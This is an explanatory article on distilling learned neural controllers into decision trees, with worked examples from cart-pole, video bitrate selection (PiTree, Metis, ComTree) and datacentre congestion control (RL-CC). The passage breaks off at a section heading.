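# Decision trees distilled from learned controllers in networks, medicine and industry

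## How a learned controller is turned into a decision tree

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures the condition of a system and chooses what to do next. A thermostat is a controller with a single threshold. Over the past decade, engineers have trained neural networks for harder control tasks, such as choosing the bitrate for the next few seconds of a video, the rate at which a computer sends data, the dose of a drug, or the setpoint of a heating system. These networks are slow on small devices, and a reader can learn almost nothing from their thousands of internal numbers about the reason for a particular choice.

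Engineers and clinical researchers have copied neural networks trained as controllers into decision trees, which are nested threshold tests such as "if the buffer holds less than five seconds of video, pick the lowest bitrate". This process is called distillation, and the network is called the teacher and the tree the student.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the methods were first tried on cart-pole, a standard control exercise. A pole is hinged on a small cart, and many times a second the controller takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step with the pole still up earns one point of reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in a run. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning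 via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a version in which a perfect run scores 200.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. The immediate reward is a poor guide because a wrong push does not lower the reward on the step where it happens; the pole only hits its limit some steps later. Two quantities account for this delay. The value V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual rule after that, so Q(s, a) equals the reward for this step plus the average V of the states that may come next. (Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one.) If a is the action the policy would have taken, Q and V are equal. For any other action, V minus Q is the expected return lost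 by departing from the policy once.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) distinguishes two main styles of training. In Q-learning, the network estimates Q, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In policy-gradient methods, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a popular example, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts those probabilities directly. A network trained with PPO does not estimate Q, which causes some trouble when the 	policy is later turned into a decision tree.

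### What the tree looks like

One cart-pole network, described in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had 38,531 trainable parameters. A tree for the same task can be as short as this one, whose thresholds are invented for illustration:

- If the pole is swinging left faster than 0.3 radians per second, push left.
- Otherwise, if it is swinging right faster than 0.3 radians per second, push right.
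- Otherwise, if it leans to the left of upright, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

The tree has three tests and four leaves, which are end points that each name an action. A tree's size is usually measured by its number of leaves. Suppose the pole leans slightly left and is swinging slowly to the right. Neither speed test applies, so the direction of the lean determines the action, and the cart moves left. A reader can also see from the tree alone that no test checks the cart's position, so nothing stops the cart from drifting off the end of the track.

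Boosting instead fits many small trees one after another, each to the error left by those before it, and sums their outputs. To follow one decision by hand, a person would have to work through every tree and add up the outputs, which Vos and Verwer count as a loss of interpretability.

The usual algorithm for fitting a single tree is CART (classification and regression trees). It starts with a table that pairs each state with the teacher's action. It finds the variable and threshold that best separate the actions, splits the table there, and repeats the search within each part. The best split is commonly the one that most reduces Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. A group of states split evenly between the actions "left" and "right" has an impurity of 0.5, a group that is nine-tenths "left" has 0.18, and a group with only one action has zero. CART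 never revises an earlier split, so the final tree may not be the best one of its size.

### Why one round of copying fails

The simplest method is to run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to the record. The tree then performs less well than its accuracy on that record suggests. *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a video player. When the tree picks a wrong bitrate, the player moves to a combination of buffer level and last bitrate that never occurred in the teacher's runs. The tree has no data there, so it is more likely to choose badly again, and each mistake takes the player further from the recorded states.

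Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student that errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits can make up to T²ε mistakes on the states it visits itself over a run of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, the bound allows ten mistakes per run, whereas a student that stayed among its teacher's states would make one mistake every ten runs on average.

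Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the student's own runs. Applied to trees, it goes like this:

1. Run the teacher and record each state together with the action the teacher took.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree control the system and note the states it reaches.
4. Query the teacher for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
5. Add these pairs to the record, fit a new tree to the whole of it, and go back to the third step.

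After a set number of rounds, the procedure returns the tree that performed best in validation. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each for the Atari game Pong. The fourth step is crucial because it records the teacher's action in states that only an error-prone student would reach. The teacher is easy to query because it is a program and, unlike a human expert, will return an action for any state at any time.

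Ross and colleagues proved that the performance gap between DAgger's best student and its teacher grows in proportion to T rather than T², provided the teacher can recover quickly from a student's mistake. The proof requires a convex loss function, roughly one with a single valley. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a tree does not provide one, so the proof does not strictly cover trees, and the case for the loop rests mostly on experiments. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled roughly 40,000 students, including trees, linear rules and small networks. One round of copying gave clearly lower returns than DAgger on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

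### Not every mistake costs the same

CART fits a tree to reproduce as many of the teacher's actions as possible. The corresponding measure is action agreement, the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for instance, fitted trees of about 1,801 leaves to 100,000 recorded pairs and measured agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs.

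High agreement with the teacher does not guarantee a high return. In a small example built by Bastani and colleagues, the student that agrees with the teacher more earns less. A corridor has a prize of 30 points down a side turning near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The teacher starts in the middle, walks left and takes the turning. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every cell except the one with the turning, so it misses the prize and collects nothing. A student that always walks right collects 29.5, although it disagrees with the teacher in every cell it passes until the last.

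They therefore changed the data that CART sees. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the DAgger loop, but before each fit it draws a fresh sample from the record in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

with V and Q taken from the teacher. The difference is the cost of the worst possible choice in that state. If V is 10 and the lowest Q is 2, the weight is 8. If V is 10 and the lowest Q is 9.5, almost any action will do and the weight is 0.5. VIPER draws the dangerous state 16 times as often as the harmless one, so CART spends its early splits on getting the dangerous one right. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, whose system Metis uses the same weight, give a plain case from video. Downloading a huge chunk with the buffer nearly empty causes a long stall, while downloading a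 slightly larger chunk under moderate conditions hardly matters.

In Pong, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, including 385 leaves, while the unweighted loop needed 7,967 nodes, including 3,984 leaves. This result covers only one game, and the weight can't always be calculated. It takes a minimum over a list of actions, which rules out teachers that output a continuous quantity such as a force. It also needs a Q, so Q. Kohler and colleagues left PPO teachers out of the weighted variant. Bastani and colleagues replaced Q with the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. A state then gets a large weight if the teacher gives some action almost no chance. This is a looser measure, since a network can give one action a much higher probability than another that would have turned out about equally well.

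### Cutting the tree back

Left alone, CART goes on splitting until every group is pure or it hits a limit, and many of the late splits do very little. Some can go for free: where two neighbouring leaves name the same action, merging them changes no decision at all. For the rest, the common method is cost-complexity pruning, which looks for the tree with the lowest total of

error + α × number of leaves.

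The penalty α is the minimum reduction in error that a split must achieve for each leaf it adds. With α at 0.1 percentage points, pruning removes a split that adds one leaf and reduces error by 0.05 points, but keeps one that reduces it by half a point. A higher α gives a smaller tree. Metis used this method to cut a video tree from as many as 1,000 leaves to 200, with little loss in performance.

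The weakness of this method is that it still measures only errors in copying the controller. A rarely used branch has little effect on that count, but it may be the one that keeps the pole from falling. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) check the return instead. Their procedure removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, runs the trimmed tree again, and accepts the cut only if the return stays above a floor. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half, repeating this until it has isolated the nodes the tree needs. The floor changes as pruning proceeds. For a tree that starts at 500 points, with a tolerance of 2% per cut and an absolute minimum of 90%, the first cut must leave at least 490 points. Each later cut may lose up to ten points compared with the previous tree, but the return may never fall below 450.

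One of their cart-pole trees shrank from eight leaves to six in this way without losing performance. On most of their tasks, return stayed about the same at first as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply. The size at which return drops differs from task to task and can't be predicted from the tree.

### The need for a simulator

Both the loop and this kind of pruning depend on running unfinished trees. Ross and colleagues explain that the loop needs this because, when the workings of the system are unknown and complex, the only way to find out which states a student reaches is to let it act. For cart-pole, a few lines of physics code are enough to simulate the system. For video, Meng, Guo and colleagues use a virtual player that replays recorded network speeds and calculates how long each chunk would have taken to download and how full the buffer would then be. This lets them test bad trees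 without disrupting anyone's video.

Medicine mostly has no equivalent. A hospital could not let an unfinished tree dose patients for 80 rounds to find out where it goes wrong. Researchers have to fit a treatment tree to hospital records, which show how patients fared under the treatments clinicians chose. The clinicians are therefore the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the recorded data. Researchers usually have to judge the tree from the records as well, by off-policy evaluation, which uses data produced under one policy to estimate how another would have performed.

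### Four views of what the trees are for

Researchers disagree about whether to distill a tree and what to use it for. Meng, Guo and colleagues want designers to build controllers as heavy as they like offline and then run a light tree in the network's place, as a deployed tree. Others keep the network in control and use the tree only as a surrogate tree, to help operators understand and debug the network. Meng, Wang and colleagues propose this as one of the main uses of Metis. Vos and Verwer, along with *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), learn the tree directly from reward, without a teacher. The reason, according to *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025), is that a small tree that imitates a complicated teacher may waste its few leaves on decisions that earn no reward. Another option is a hand-written rule or a different kind of explanation. For cart-pole,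 *CDT* (2020) quotes a one-line rule that pushes right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero, and left otherwise.

Which of these is right depends on how much return a tree loses by the time it is small enough for a person to read, whether records of what clinicians did can show that a tree would have done better, and whether a readable tree changes what people do. On the last question, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used a questionnaire that asked people to work out which way a printed cart-pole tree would push. But an operator or a doctor who can follow a tree on paper may still not trust it, or may trust it too much.

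## Trees that replace neural networks in video players

Video players are a good test of the argument for replacing a neural network with a decision tree. A player makes a decision every few seconds, often inside a web page on a cheap phone, and a bad decision can freeze the video.

### How a player chooses a bitrate

A streaming service encodes each video at several bitrates and cuts every version into short chunks. The chunks line up across versions, so a player can fetch one chunk at a high bitrate and the next at a low one. *A Quantization Problem Posed by Adaptive Streaming* (2026) describes how the player chooses among them, a process called adaptive bitrate selection. The player times its downloads to estimate the connection speed, then requests the next chunk at a bitrate that speed can support. Because the speed fluctuates, the player also keeps a buffer of downloaded video and chooses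 bitrates conservatively.

A four-second chunk of video encoded at 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps) contains 17.2 megabits and takes just over 13 seconds to arrive over a 1.3 Mbps connection. If the buffer holds eight seconds of video when the download begins, the picture freezes for about five seconds. Encoded at 0.3 Mbps, the same chunk would arrive in under a second but look much worse.

Many players follow handwritten rules. One family of rules, which includes BBA, chooses the bitrate from the buffer level alone. RobustMPC, another widely used benchmark, forecasts the connection speed and calculates the best bitrates for the next several chunks. According to *Karma* (2023), RobustMPC also compares its past forecasts with the actual speeds to guard against forecasting errors.

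Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh published in 2017, uses a neural network to choose the bitrate of each video chunk. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) lists the network's 25 inputs: the last bitrate, the download speed and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the number of chunks left, and the sizes of the six available versions of the next chunk. The network outputs one number for each available bitrate. In the standard test, the bitrates are 0.3, 0.75, 1.2, 1.85, 2.85 and 4.3 Mbps.

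Pensieve's network makes decisions itself, and *Learning in situ* (2019) points out that training such a network requires an environment that responds to each choice. Pensieve therefore uses reinforcement learning in a simulated player. A network that only predicted download times could instead learn from records of past downloads. *Cross-Layer Effects on Training Neural Algorithms for Video Streaming* (2018) explains that Pensieve's reward is the score engineers use to judge the finished stream.

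### Scoring a stream

That score is quality of experience (QoE):

QoE = total quality of all chunks − μ × seconds of stalling − total change in quality between neighbouring chunks.

In the most common version, a chunk's quality is its bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the points from a chunk at the top bitrate. A logarithmic version adds the same number of points for each doubling of the bitrate. A third version favours high definition by giving the six bitrates 1, 2, 3, 12, 15 and 20 points, and it subtracts 8 points for each second of stalling. Researchers often divide the total by the number of chunks to compare videos of different lengths.

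Action agreement can mislead because of the stall penalty. Suppose a network streams 100 chunks at an average of 2 Mbps without stalling. Leaving aside changes of bitrate, it scores 200. A tree makes the same choice for 98 of the chunks, but its two wrong choices each cause a five-second stall. The stalls subtract 2 × 5 × 4.3 = 43 points, more than a fifth of the score, despite 98% agreement. Suppose instead that each mistake was to choose 1.85 Mbps for a single chunk where the network would have stayed at 2.85. Agreement would still be 98%, but the tree would lose only three points per mistake, one for the lower bitrate and two for the step down and back up.

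Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found a milder form of this in practice. They generated about 160,000 trees that each matched between 90.6% and 90.9% of their teacher's choices. On one set of recorded connections, where a typical QoE score was about 0.76 per chunk, the trees' scores still varied by up to 0.12.

### Design heavy, ship light

For services that deploy video players, the case for trees begins with *PiTree* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Researchers were building controllers that needed more and more computation, while viewers were moving to phones, which already accounted for 62% of online video views in 2018. A service that wanted to use one of these controllers could simplify it, as FastMPC does by looking up RobustMPC's decisions in a precomputed table, but this cut performance by up to 30%. Its other option was to run the controller on its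 own servers and have every player send a request before each chunk of video. But in the paper's load tests, one processor core could answer only 20 to 1,000 requests a second, and a single popular stream can have millions of viewers.

PiTree separates design from deployment by converting the finished controller, however large, into a decision tree that a web page can run as ordinary if-statements in JavaScript.

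Replacing the network only works if a small tree can represent its policy. Meng, Guo and colleagues, in the extended version of the work, argue that it usually can, because neural networks succeed at bitrate selection mainly because they are easy to train. Reinforcement learning can adjust a network's weights slightly after each batch of experience, but a tree has no such weights, so training one from scratch is much harder, even if the resulting policy would be fairly simple. On this view, engineers need the network to find a good policy and can then replace it with a tree.

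### What PiTree's trees lost

PiTree runs the DAgger loop inside a virtual player, and 500 rounds took at most 2.3 hours per controller. It differs from the usual method mainly in how it measures the error that CART reduces. PiTree divides the gap between the tree's bitrate and the teacher's by the full range of bitrates and squares the result, rather than counting wrong bitrates. Choosing 2.85 Mbps instead of 1.85 gives an error of 0.0625, while choosing 4.3 instead of 0.3 gives an error of 1, 16 times as large. This steers CART away from the largest mistakes. But the error doesn't depend on the buffer, so the same mistake counts equally whether the player has two seconds of video in reserve or fifty.

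Meng, Guo and colleagues copied three controllers into decision trees. The tree for RobustMPC has 500 leaves, and the trees for Pensieve and HotDASH, an extension of Pensieve with two networks, have 100 each. RobustMPC is an optimisation program, not a neural network, but the method can still copy it because it only requires a teacher that returns one fixed answer for each state.

The researchers tested the trees on seven sets of recorded connection speeds: Norwegian 3G, American broadband in 2016 and again in 2018, an earlier streaming study called Oboe, 4G on high-speed trains, 4G around Ghent on foot, by bicycle and in various vehicles, and 4G in their own building. They also made a second test video with bitrates up to 40 Mbps, because on a modern connection a player can take the standard video's top bitrate of 4.3 Mbps every time, which doesn't test how well it chooses.

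Averaged over all recordings and all three versions of QoE, each tree lost less than 3%. For individual combinations of controller, recording and score, most median losses were below 5%. Among the parts of the Pensieve tree's score, the median bitrate fell by 2.6%, while stalls and changes of bitrate improved slightly, so the tree seems to have been a little more cautious than its teacher.

The 3% loss is a percentage of a rescaled score. Meng, Guo and colleagues rescaled all scores to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 because QoE can be negative, which makes ratios meaningless. For an average stream, a 3% loss on that scale is 0.03 standard deviations. Jia and colleagues measured a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 1.30 for a PiTree tree on American broadband. With that spread, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points, or between 4% and 5% of the mean, which is still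 small but larger than the headline 3%.

### What they saved

The plain player page in these tests was 381 KB. A tree with 100 leaves increased it to 383 KB, and a tree with 2,000 leaves added 13%. Running Pensieve in the browser increased the page to 1,750 KB. On a 1.2 Mbps connection, this added ten seconds to the wait before the video could start, compared with 10 milliseconds for the 100-leaf tree.

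The trees also chose bitrates faster, taking less than a millisecond on average. The original controllers could take about a second, a serious delay when some services use two-second chunks. Meng, Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on both a phone and a PC. A player using the trees needed less than 7% more memory than one that always picks the lowest bitrate.

To estimate server costs, they took YouTube as an extreme case. A billion hours of viewing a day means about 40 million people watching at any moment, and a four-core rented server cost $0.188 an hour. They concluded that remote decision-making could cost millions of dollars a month. As a rough check, if each viewer needs a decision every four seconds, the service has to answer 10 million requests a second. If each core handles 1,000 requests a second, that takes 2,500 servers and about $340,000 a month; at 20 requests a second,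 it takes 125,000 servers and about $17 million. Running a tree in the player avoids this cost entirely, so the saving depends heavily on which controller the service would otherwise have run.

The load-time saving applies only when a web player has to download the network along with the page. An installed app could include the network from the start, and then only the decision time and memory would matter.

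Meng, Guo and colleagues also streamed over real networks. Their overview lists four wide-area networks, but they report results for only three: broadband from Beijing to Shenyang, broadband from Beijing to Hangzhou, and China Mobile's 4G. In February 2020 they used a laptop to load the high-bitrate video 100 times on each network with each controller, for a total of more than 50 hours of viewing. The lowest median score for the tree, a 500-leaf copy of RobustMPC, was 98% of the original's. They report only that results for the other controllers were similar, so the published real-network numbers don't include a tree copied from a neural network.

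### A bound that guarantees little

PiTree comes with a mathematical guarantee, which its designers hope will make operators more confident about using it. For a video of T chunks, it says that at least one tree from the training loop will satisfy

root-mean-square error ≤ √((1 + log T) / T) × (highest bitrate − lowest bitrate).

The error here is the gap between the tree's bitrate and the teacher's. The standard test video lasts 193 seconds, or 49 four-second chunks, counting the shorter last one. The natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89, so (1 + 3.89) / 49 is about 0.1, and its square root is about 0.316. Multiplying that by the range of 4,000 kilobits per second (kbps) gives a bound of about 1,260 kbps.

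That limit is so loose that a tree could stay within it while choosing 750 kbps for every chunk where its teacher chose 1,850 kbps. The trees' actual errors were much smaller, below a tenth of the range, or 400 kbps.

The bound gets tighter as videos get longer. For a two-hour film of 1,800 chunks, it falls to about 275 kbps, less than the smallest step between two bitrates. But it limits only the average gap, so it still permits a few terrible choices. Squaring both sides and multiplying by T shows that the total squared error can reach (1 + log T) times the squared range. The tree could therefore pick the highest bitrate instead of the lowest four times in the short video and eight times in the film. If each of the four choices caused a five-second stall, the stalls would subtract 86 points, while 49 chunks at a steady 2 Mbps earn only 98.

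PiTree's proof also has a flaw. It uses a theorem that compares a learner with the best single fixed choice, then sets the error of that fixed choice to zero. As written, this step holds only if the teacher picks the same bitrate for every chunk, which would make an adaptive controller unnecessary. The evidence for PiTree comes from its experiments, and the bound deserves little weight from operators.

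### Metis on the same controller

Meng, Wang and colleagues built Metis mainly to help operators understand networks, but they also tested its Pensieve tree as a replacement for the neural network. The tree was pruned to 200 leaves, twice as many as PiTree's. In a separate comparison, weighting the sample by how much harm a bad choice would do improved QoE on 73% of the recorded connections.

The Metis tree's average QoE was within 0.6% of Pensieve's on both Norwegian 3G and American broadband. At 1.2 Mbps, the tree cut the extra loading time from 9.36 seconds to 60 milliseconds. It also reduced the controller's extra memory use by a factor of 4 on average and 6.6 at its peak. Metis's QoE loss can't be compared directly with PiTree's, because the two studies used different recordings and PiTree's percentages are on the rescaled scores.

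Meng, Wang and colleagues call the 0.6% loss in QoE negligible beside the 14% gain over earlier methods that they credit to Pensieve. They also say that a 1% improvement in QoE matters to a company like YouTube because it serves so many videos. By that standard, the loss is small but could still matter, and a service would have to weigh it against the faster start.

### Smaller trees and faster connections

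The most recent substantial work on bitrate trees is ComTree, which Jia and colleagues presented in October 2025. They wanted trees that developers could understand and modify, so they changed how the tree is fitted. ComTree searches over whole trees, with a maximum depth of six, for the one with the lowest sum of the copying error rate and a penalty of 0.05 percentage points per leaf. CART instead fixes one split at a time.

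An exhaustive search of that kind is impossible on the raw data, because turning every threshold on Pensieve's 25 inputs into a yes-or-no column produces 704,661 columns. Jia and colleagues first fitted boosted trees and discarded columns that made no difference to accuracy until 40 to 60 remained. They then kept every tree whose total was within 5% of the best one. Nearly all of these trees had 19 to 21 leaves. Two large language models then compared the trees in pairs for readability.

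The best tree was tested on recordings from Norway, from Oboe, and from two periods on Puffer, a platform for streaming experiments. The table shows average quality of experience (QoE) per chunk. Both trees are copies of Pensieve.

| Controller | Norway | Oboe | Puffer, October | Puffer, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComTree | 0.93 | 2.11 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| PiTree | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
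| Pensieve | 0.92 | 2.10 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| RobustMPC | 0.85 | 2.16 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| BBA | 0.64 | 1.84 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

On the Norway and Oboe recordings, about 20 leaves were enough to match the network. On the Puffer recordings, both trees, ComTree and PiTree, did much better than Pensieve, the network they had copied. Pensieve's scores on those recordings had standard deviations of 12.7 and 10.5, compared with 2.3 and 3.0 for ComTree, so a few disastrous streams probably lowered its average. Jia and colleagues think the tree did better because it draws smoother boundaries between bitrates. That may be right, but they don't test it separately, and it would be unwise to count on a copy being better than the original. They report overall averages of 1.15 for ComTree, 1.11 for PiTree and 0.71 for Pensieve, although Pensieve's four scores in the table average 0.80.

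If the deployers are right, a better teacher should also produce a better tree. Jia and colleagues checked this with Merina, a more recent neural controller that adapts to different network conditions. Merina averaged 1.20 over the four sets of recordings. Its tree averaged 1.18, slightly higher than the tree copied from Pensieve, which is consistent with the prediction.

The same study contains the worst result for a deployed tree. Jia and colleagues trained a PiTree tree on American broadband averaging 1.3 Mbps and then ran it on 5G recordings averaging 347 Mbps. On the slow connections it beat the other controllers in the comparison, scoring 0.88 against 0.83 for RobustMPC and 0.61 for BBA. On 5G it came last, scoring 3.81 against 4.12 for RobustMPC and 3.99 for BBA. A player on such a fast connection can simply choose the top bitrate nearly every time, but the tree was slow to raise the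 bitrate. In PiTree's own transfer tests, trees had kept more than 97% of their score on unfamiliar recordings, but those tests covered only three older sets of recordings, none of which averaged much above 5 Mbps.

Jia and colleagues tried to fix this kind of failure by editing the tree, removing one test and sending a whole branch to the top bitrate. They expected this obvious edit to help, but the score fell to 3.77 on 5G and slipped on broadband too. Their tree had 31 leaves and used 14 inputs, whereas ComTree's most readable tree used only three: the buffer, the last bitrate and the last measured speed. After a language model rewrote it for 5G, ComTree's tree scored 4.16 and narrowly beat RobustMPC. No human developer took part in that test, so it's only indirect evidence that engineers would find the smaller tree easier to maintain.

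### Use by real services

None of these studies describes a video service running a distilled tree for its ordinary viewers, and there seems to be no other public record of one. Meng, Guo and colleagues leave large-scale deployment to future work. ComTree's trial outside the simulator ran each controller for three five-minute sessions on a public WiFi network.

The closest thing to a production result is for a neural network similar to Pensieve, which Pensieve's designers tried on video traffic at Facebook. According to *Learning in situ*, it raised the bitrate by 1.6%, much less than Pensieve's gains in simulation. PiTree's tree version of Pensieve had a median bitrate 2.6% lower than the original's, which would more than cancel a gain of that size. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different players and networks. But a service would need to know how much the neural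 network gains on its own traffic before it could call the tree's loss negligible.

Chao Zhou, one of PiTree's designers, worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and the paper cites the company's own count of 20 billion videos on its service. This does not show that Kuaishou ever used the trees.

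## Trees that replace neural networks in congestion control

A video player chooses a bitrate every few seconds, but a network card in a datacentre may have to change its sending rate every few microseconds, which can be too fast for even a small neural network.

### How senders share a link

When computers send data faster than a shared link can carry it, the excess waits in a queue at the switch in front of the link. The queue delays every packet that joins it, and once it is full the switch drops new arrivals. A congestion control algorithm sets the sending machine's rate and aims to keep the link busy and the queue short. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (Sharan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is hard because congestion happens inside the network while the algorithm runs at its edge. The algorithm has to infer the state of the queue from lost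 packets and from the round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement.

The classic rule raises the sending rate by a fixed amount until there is a sign of congestion, then halves it. If two senders share a link, one at 80 Mbps and the other at 20, halving gives 40 and 10, which cuts the gap from 60 to 30. Adding 5 to both doesn't change the gap, so after many rounds the two rates are nearly equal. If both senders only multiplied their rates by the same factors, the first would keep sending four times as much as the second.

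### Why a network card has two microseconds

Datacentres increasingly use remote direct memory access, in which network cards move data between two servers' memories without involving the main processors. This makes round trips very short. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) puts them at around 10 microseconds, and *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) gives 5 to 10 microseconds for NVIDIA's newer equipment.

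A controller that reacts to round-trip times has to decide well within one round trip, or the queue will have changed before it acts. Fuhrer and colleagues therefore allowed about 2 microseconds between receiving a measurement and changing the rate. At 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), a sender transmits 25 kilobytes in that time. One version of their neural network took 450 microseconds, long enough to transmit 5.6 megabytes. The two handwritten algorithms they compared it with, DCQCN and Swift, both decide in under 2 microseconds.

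### How RL-CC sets a rate

*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2021) describes RL-CC, a congestion controller trained by reinforcement learning at NVIDIA and tested in simulation. Each flow (connection) runs its own copy of the same policy. The copy has access to the flow's current and past rates, the flow's round-trip time and its own earlier decisions, but to nothing about other flows. Its output multiplies the flow's rate, so an output of 1.1 raises the rate by 10%.

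The reward has to lead flows that know nothing of each other to a fair split. In the version that Fuhrer and colleagues used, it is

reward = −(target − max(inflation − β, 0) × √rate)².

Inflation is the round-trip time divided by its value in an empty network. With β set to 1.5, round-trip times of up to 1.5 times that value count as no congestion. The reward has a maximum of zero, reached when the product of excess inflation and √rate equals the target of 0.064.

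Two flows in the same queue have the same inflation, so their products differ only in the √rate term. For example, if inflation is 1.6 and the flows send at 0.64 and 0.36 of the link's capacity, the faster flow's product is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is above the target, so it should slow down. The slower flow's product is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is below the target, so it should speed up. Because the faster flow gets the smaller multiplier, a controller that only multiplies rates can still end with equal shares.

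The same target works for any number of flows because, when N flows each send at their fair share, the average queue grows with √N while √rate shrinks by a factor of √N. On this scale, inflation should settle at about 1.5 + 0.064 × √N, which is 2.0 for 64 flows and 4.4 for 2,048.

### From 450 microseconds to 0.9

The original network had two ordinary layers followed by a recurrent layer, which gives the network a memory by carrying numbers over from one decision to the next. It had 2,753 weights and had to store 32 numbers for every flow. The programmable congestion-control processor on NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx card has only hundreds of bytes of memory and can't do floating-point arithmetic.

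Fuhrer and colleagues first converted the weights to integers, replaced the network's nonlinear functions with lookup tables and trained smaller versions. A decision still took about 450 microseconds. They then removed the recurrent layer and fed the network a sliding window of past inputs instead. This let them use a network with a single hidden layer, which took 17 microseconds per decision.

The window also made the policy suitable for distillation into a tree. A recurrent network carries state from one step to the next, so it can return different actions for the same input. A tree fitted to those inputs could not reproduce the difference, because it has no memory. With the window, the network's input contains everything that affects its action.

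For the last step, the researchers recorded several runs of the trained network and fitted boosted trees to its multipliers. If the network's output is 0.90 and the trees so far add up to 0.94, the next tree is fitted to the difference, −0.04. They allowed up to ten trees, each at most four tests deep, so a decision needs no more than 40 threshold tests and a short sum. Each decision took 0.9 microseconds.

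The reported 500-fold speed-up is correct if the starting point is the recurrent network. Replacing the memory with a window made the controller about 26 times faster, and switching to trees made it about 19 times faster again. The trees were apparently fitted in a single round of copying, without the DAgger loop. This seems to have been good enough here, perhaps because the effect of a slightly wrong multiplier shows up in the next round-trip time and the policy can correct it.

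### What the trees lost, and what they saved

To test how much copying alone reduced performance, Fuhrer and colleagues simulated the 17-microsecond network and the trees with the same decision time of 2 microseconds. They measured goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, excluding retransmissions, as a fraction of the link's capacity. Both controllers reached 0.92 with 64 flows and 0.90 with 512 and 2,048 flows. Average delays differed by about 1%, and the trees' delays were sometimes shorter.

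On real cards, the decision times were no longer equal. The next table shows goodput on a cluster of seven cards and one switch, with several machines sending to a single receiver.

| Flows | Recurrent network (450 µs) | Smaller network (17 µs) | Boosted trees (0.9 µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

With 16 flows, the distilled trees had about 5% lower goodput than the neural networks. With 64 flows, the networks reached only a third of the link's capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow, while the trees lost fewer than two per flow.

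The smaller network was 26 times as fast as the recurrent one but did no better. Both took longer than a round trip, and speeding up a controller seems to help little if it still takes that long. The simulated comparison began at 64 flows, so it doesn't show whether copying errors or something about the real hardware caused the loss at 16. The original network would have been the better choice on a cluster where links only ever carried a few flows.

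### The comparison with handwritten algorithms

Fuhrer and colleagues then put the trees on a cluster of 64 servers with 100 Gbps links and compared them with DCQCN and Swift. DCQCN slows down when switches mark packets to warn of congestion. Swift compares the measured delay with a target.

When many servers sent data to one, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than RL-CC but much longer delays. When every server sent data to every other, RL-CC had higher goodput and lower delay than DCQCN at every scale tested. A third benchmark measured how long a group of servers takes to exchange messages of various sizes. RL-CC was fastest at every size except 32 bytes, where Fuhrer and colleagues think it cuts its rate too quickly. In a fourth test, on the seven-card cluster, 50 or 100 short flows suddenly joined a few long ones. RL-CC made room for the short flows fastest and recovered fastest once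 they had finished.

RL-CC, Swift and DCQCN differ most clearly in how many packets they lose. Across ten tests, RL-CC never lost more than 2.8 packets per flow on average, while Swift lost up to 10.1. DCQCN lost 886 in one test where the other two lost none.

The result against DCQCN is stronger evidence than the one against Swift. DCQCN ran in its official implementation, but no official version of Swift was available, so Fuhrer and colleagues wrote their own, which they call a best effort. The performance of handwritten algorithms depends heavily on tuning, and a version tuned by Google's engineers might have performed better. HPCC, a third algorithm, needs measurements that the cluster's switches could not supply, so only the earlier simulations include it. All the traffic was synthetic, and RL-CC had trained on the same many-to-one and all-to-all patterns, although in a much smaller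 simulated network.

### Fast trees that nobody read

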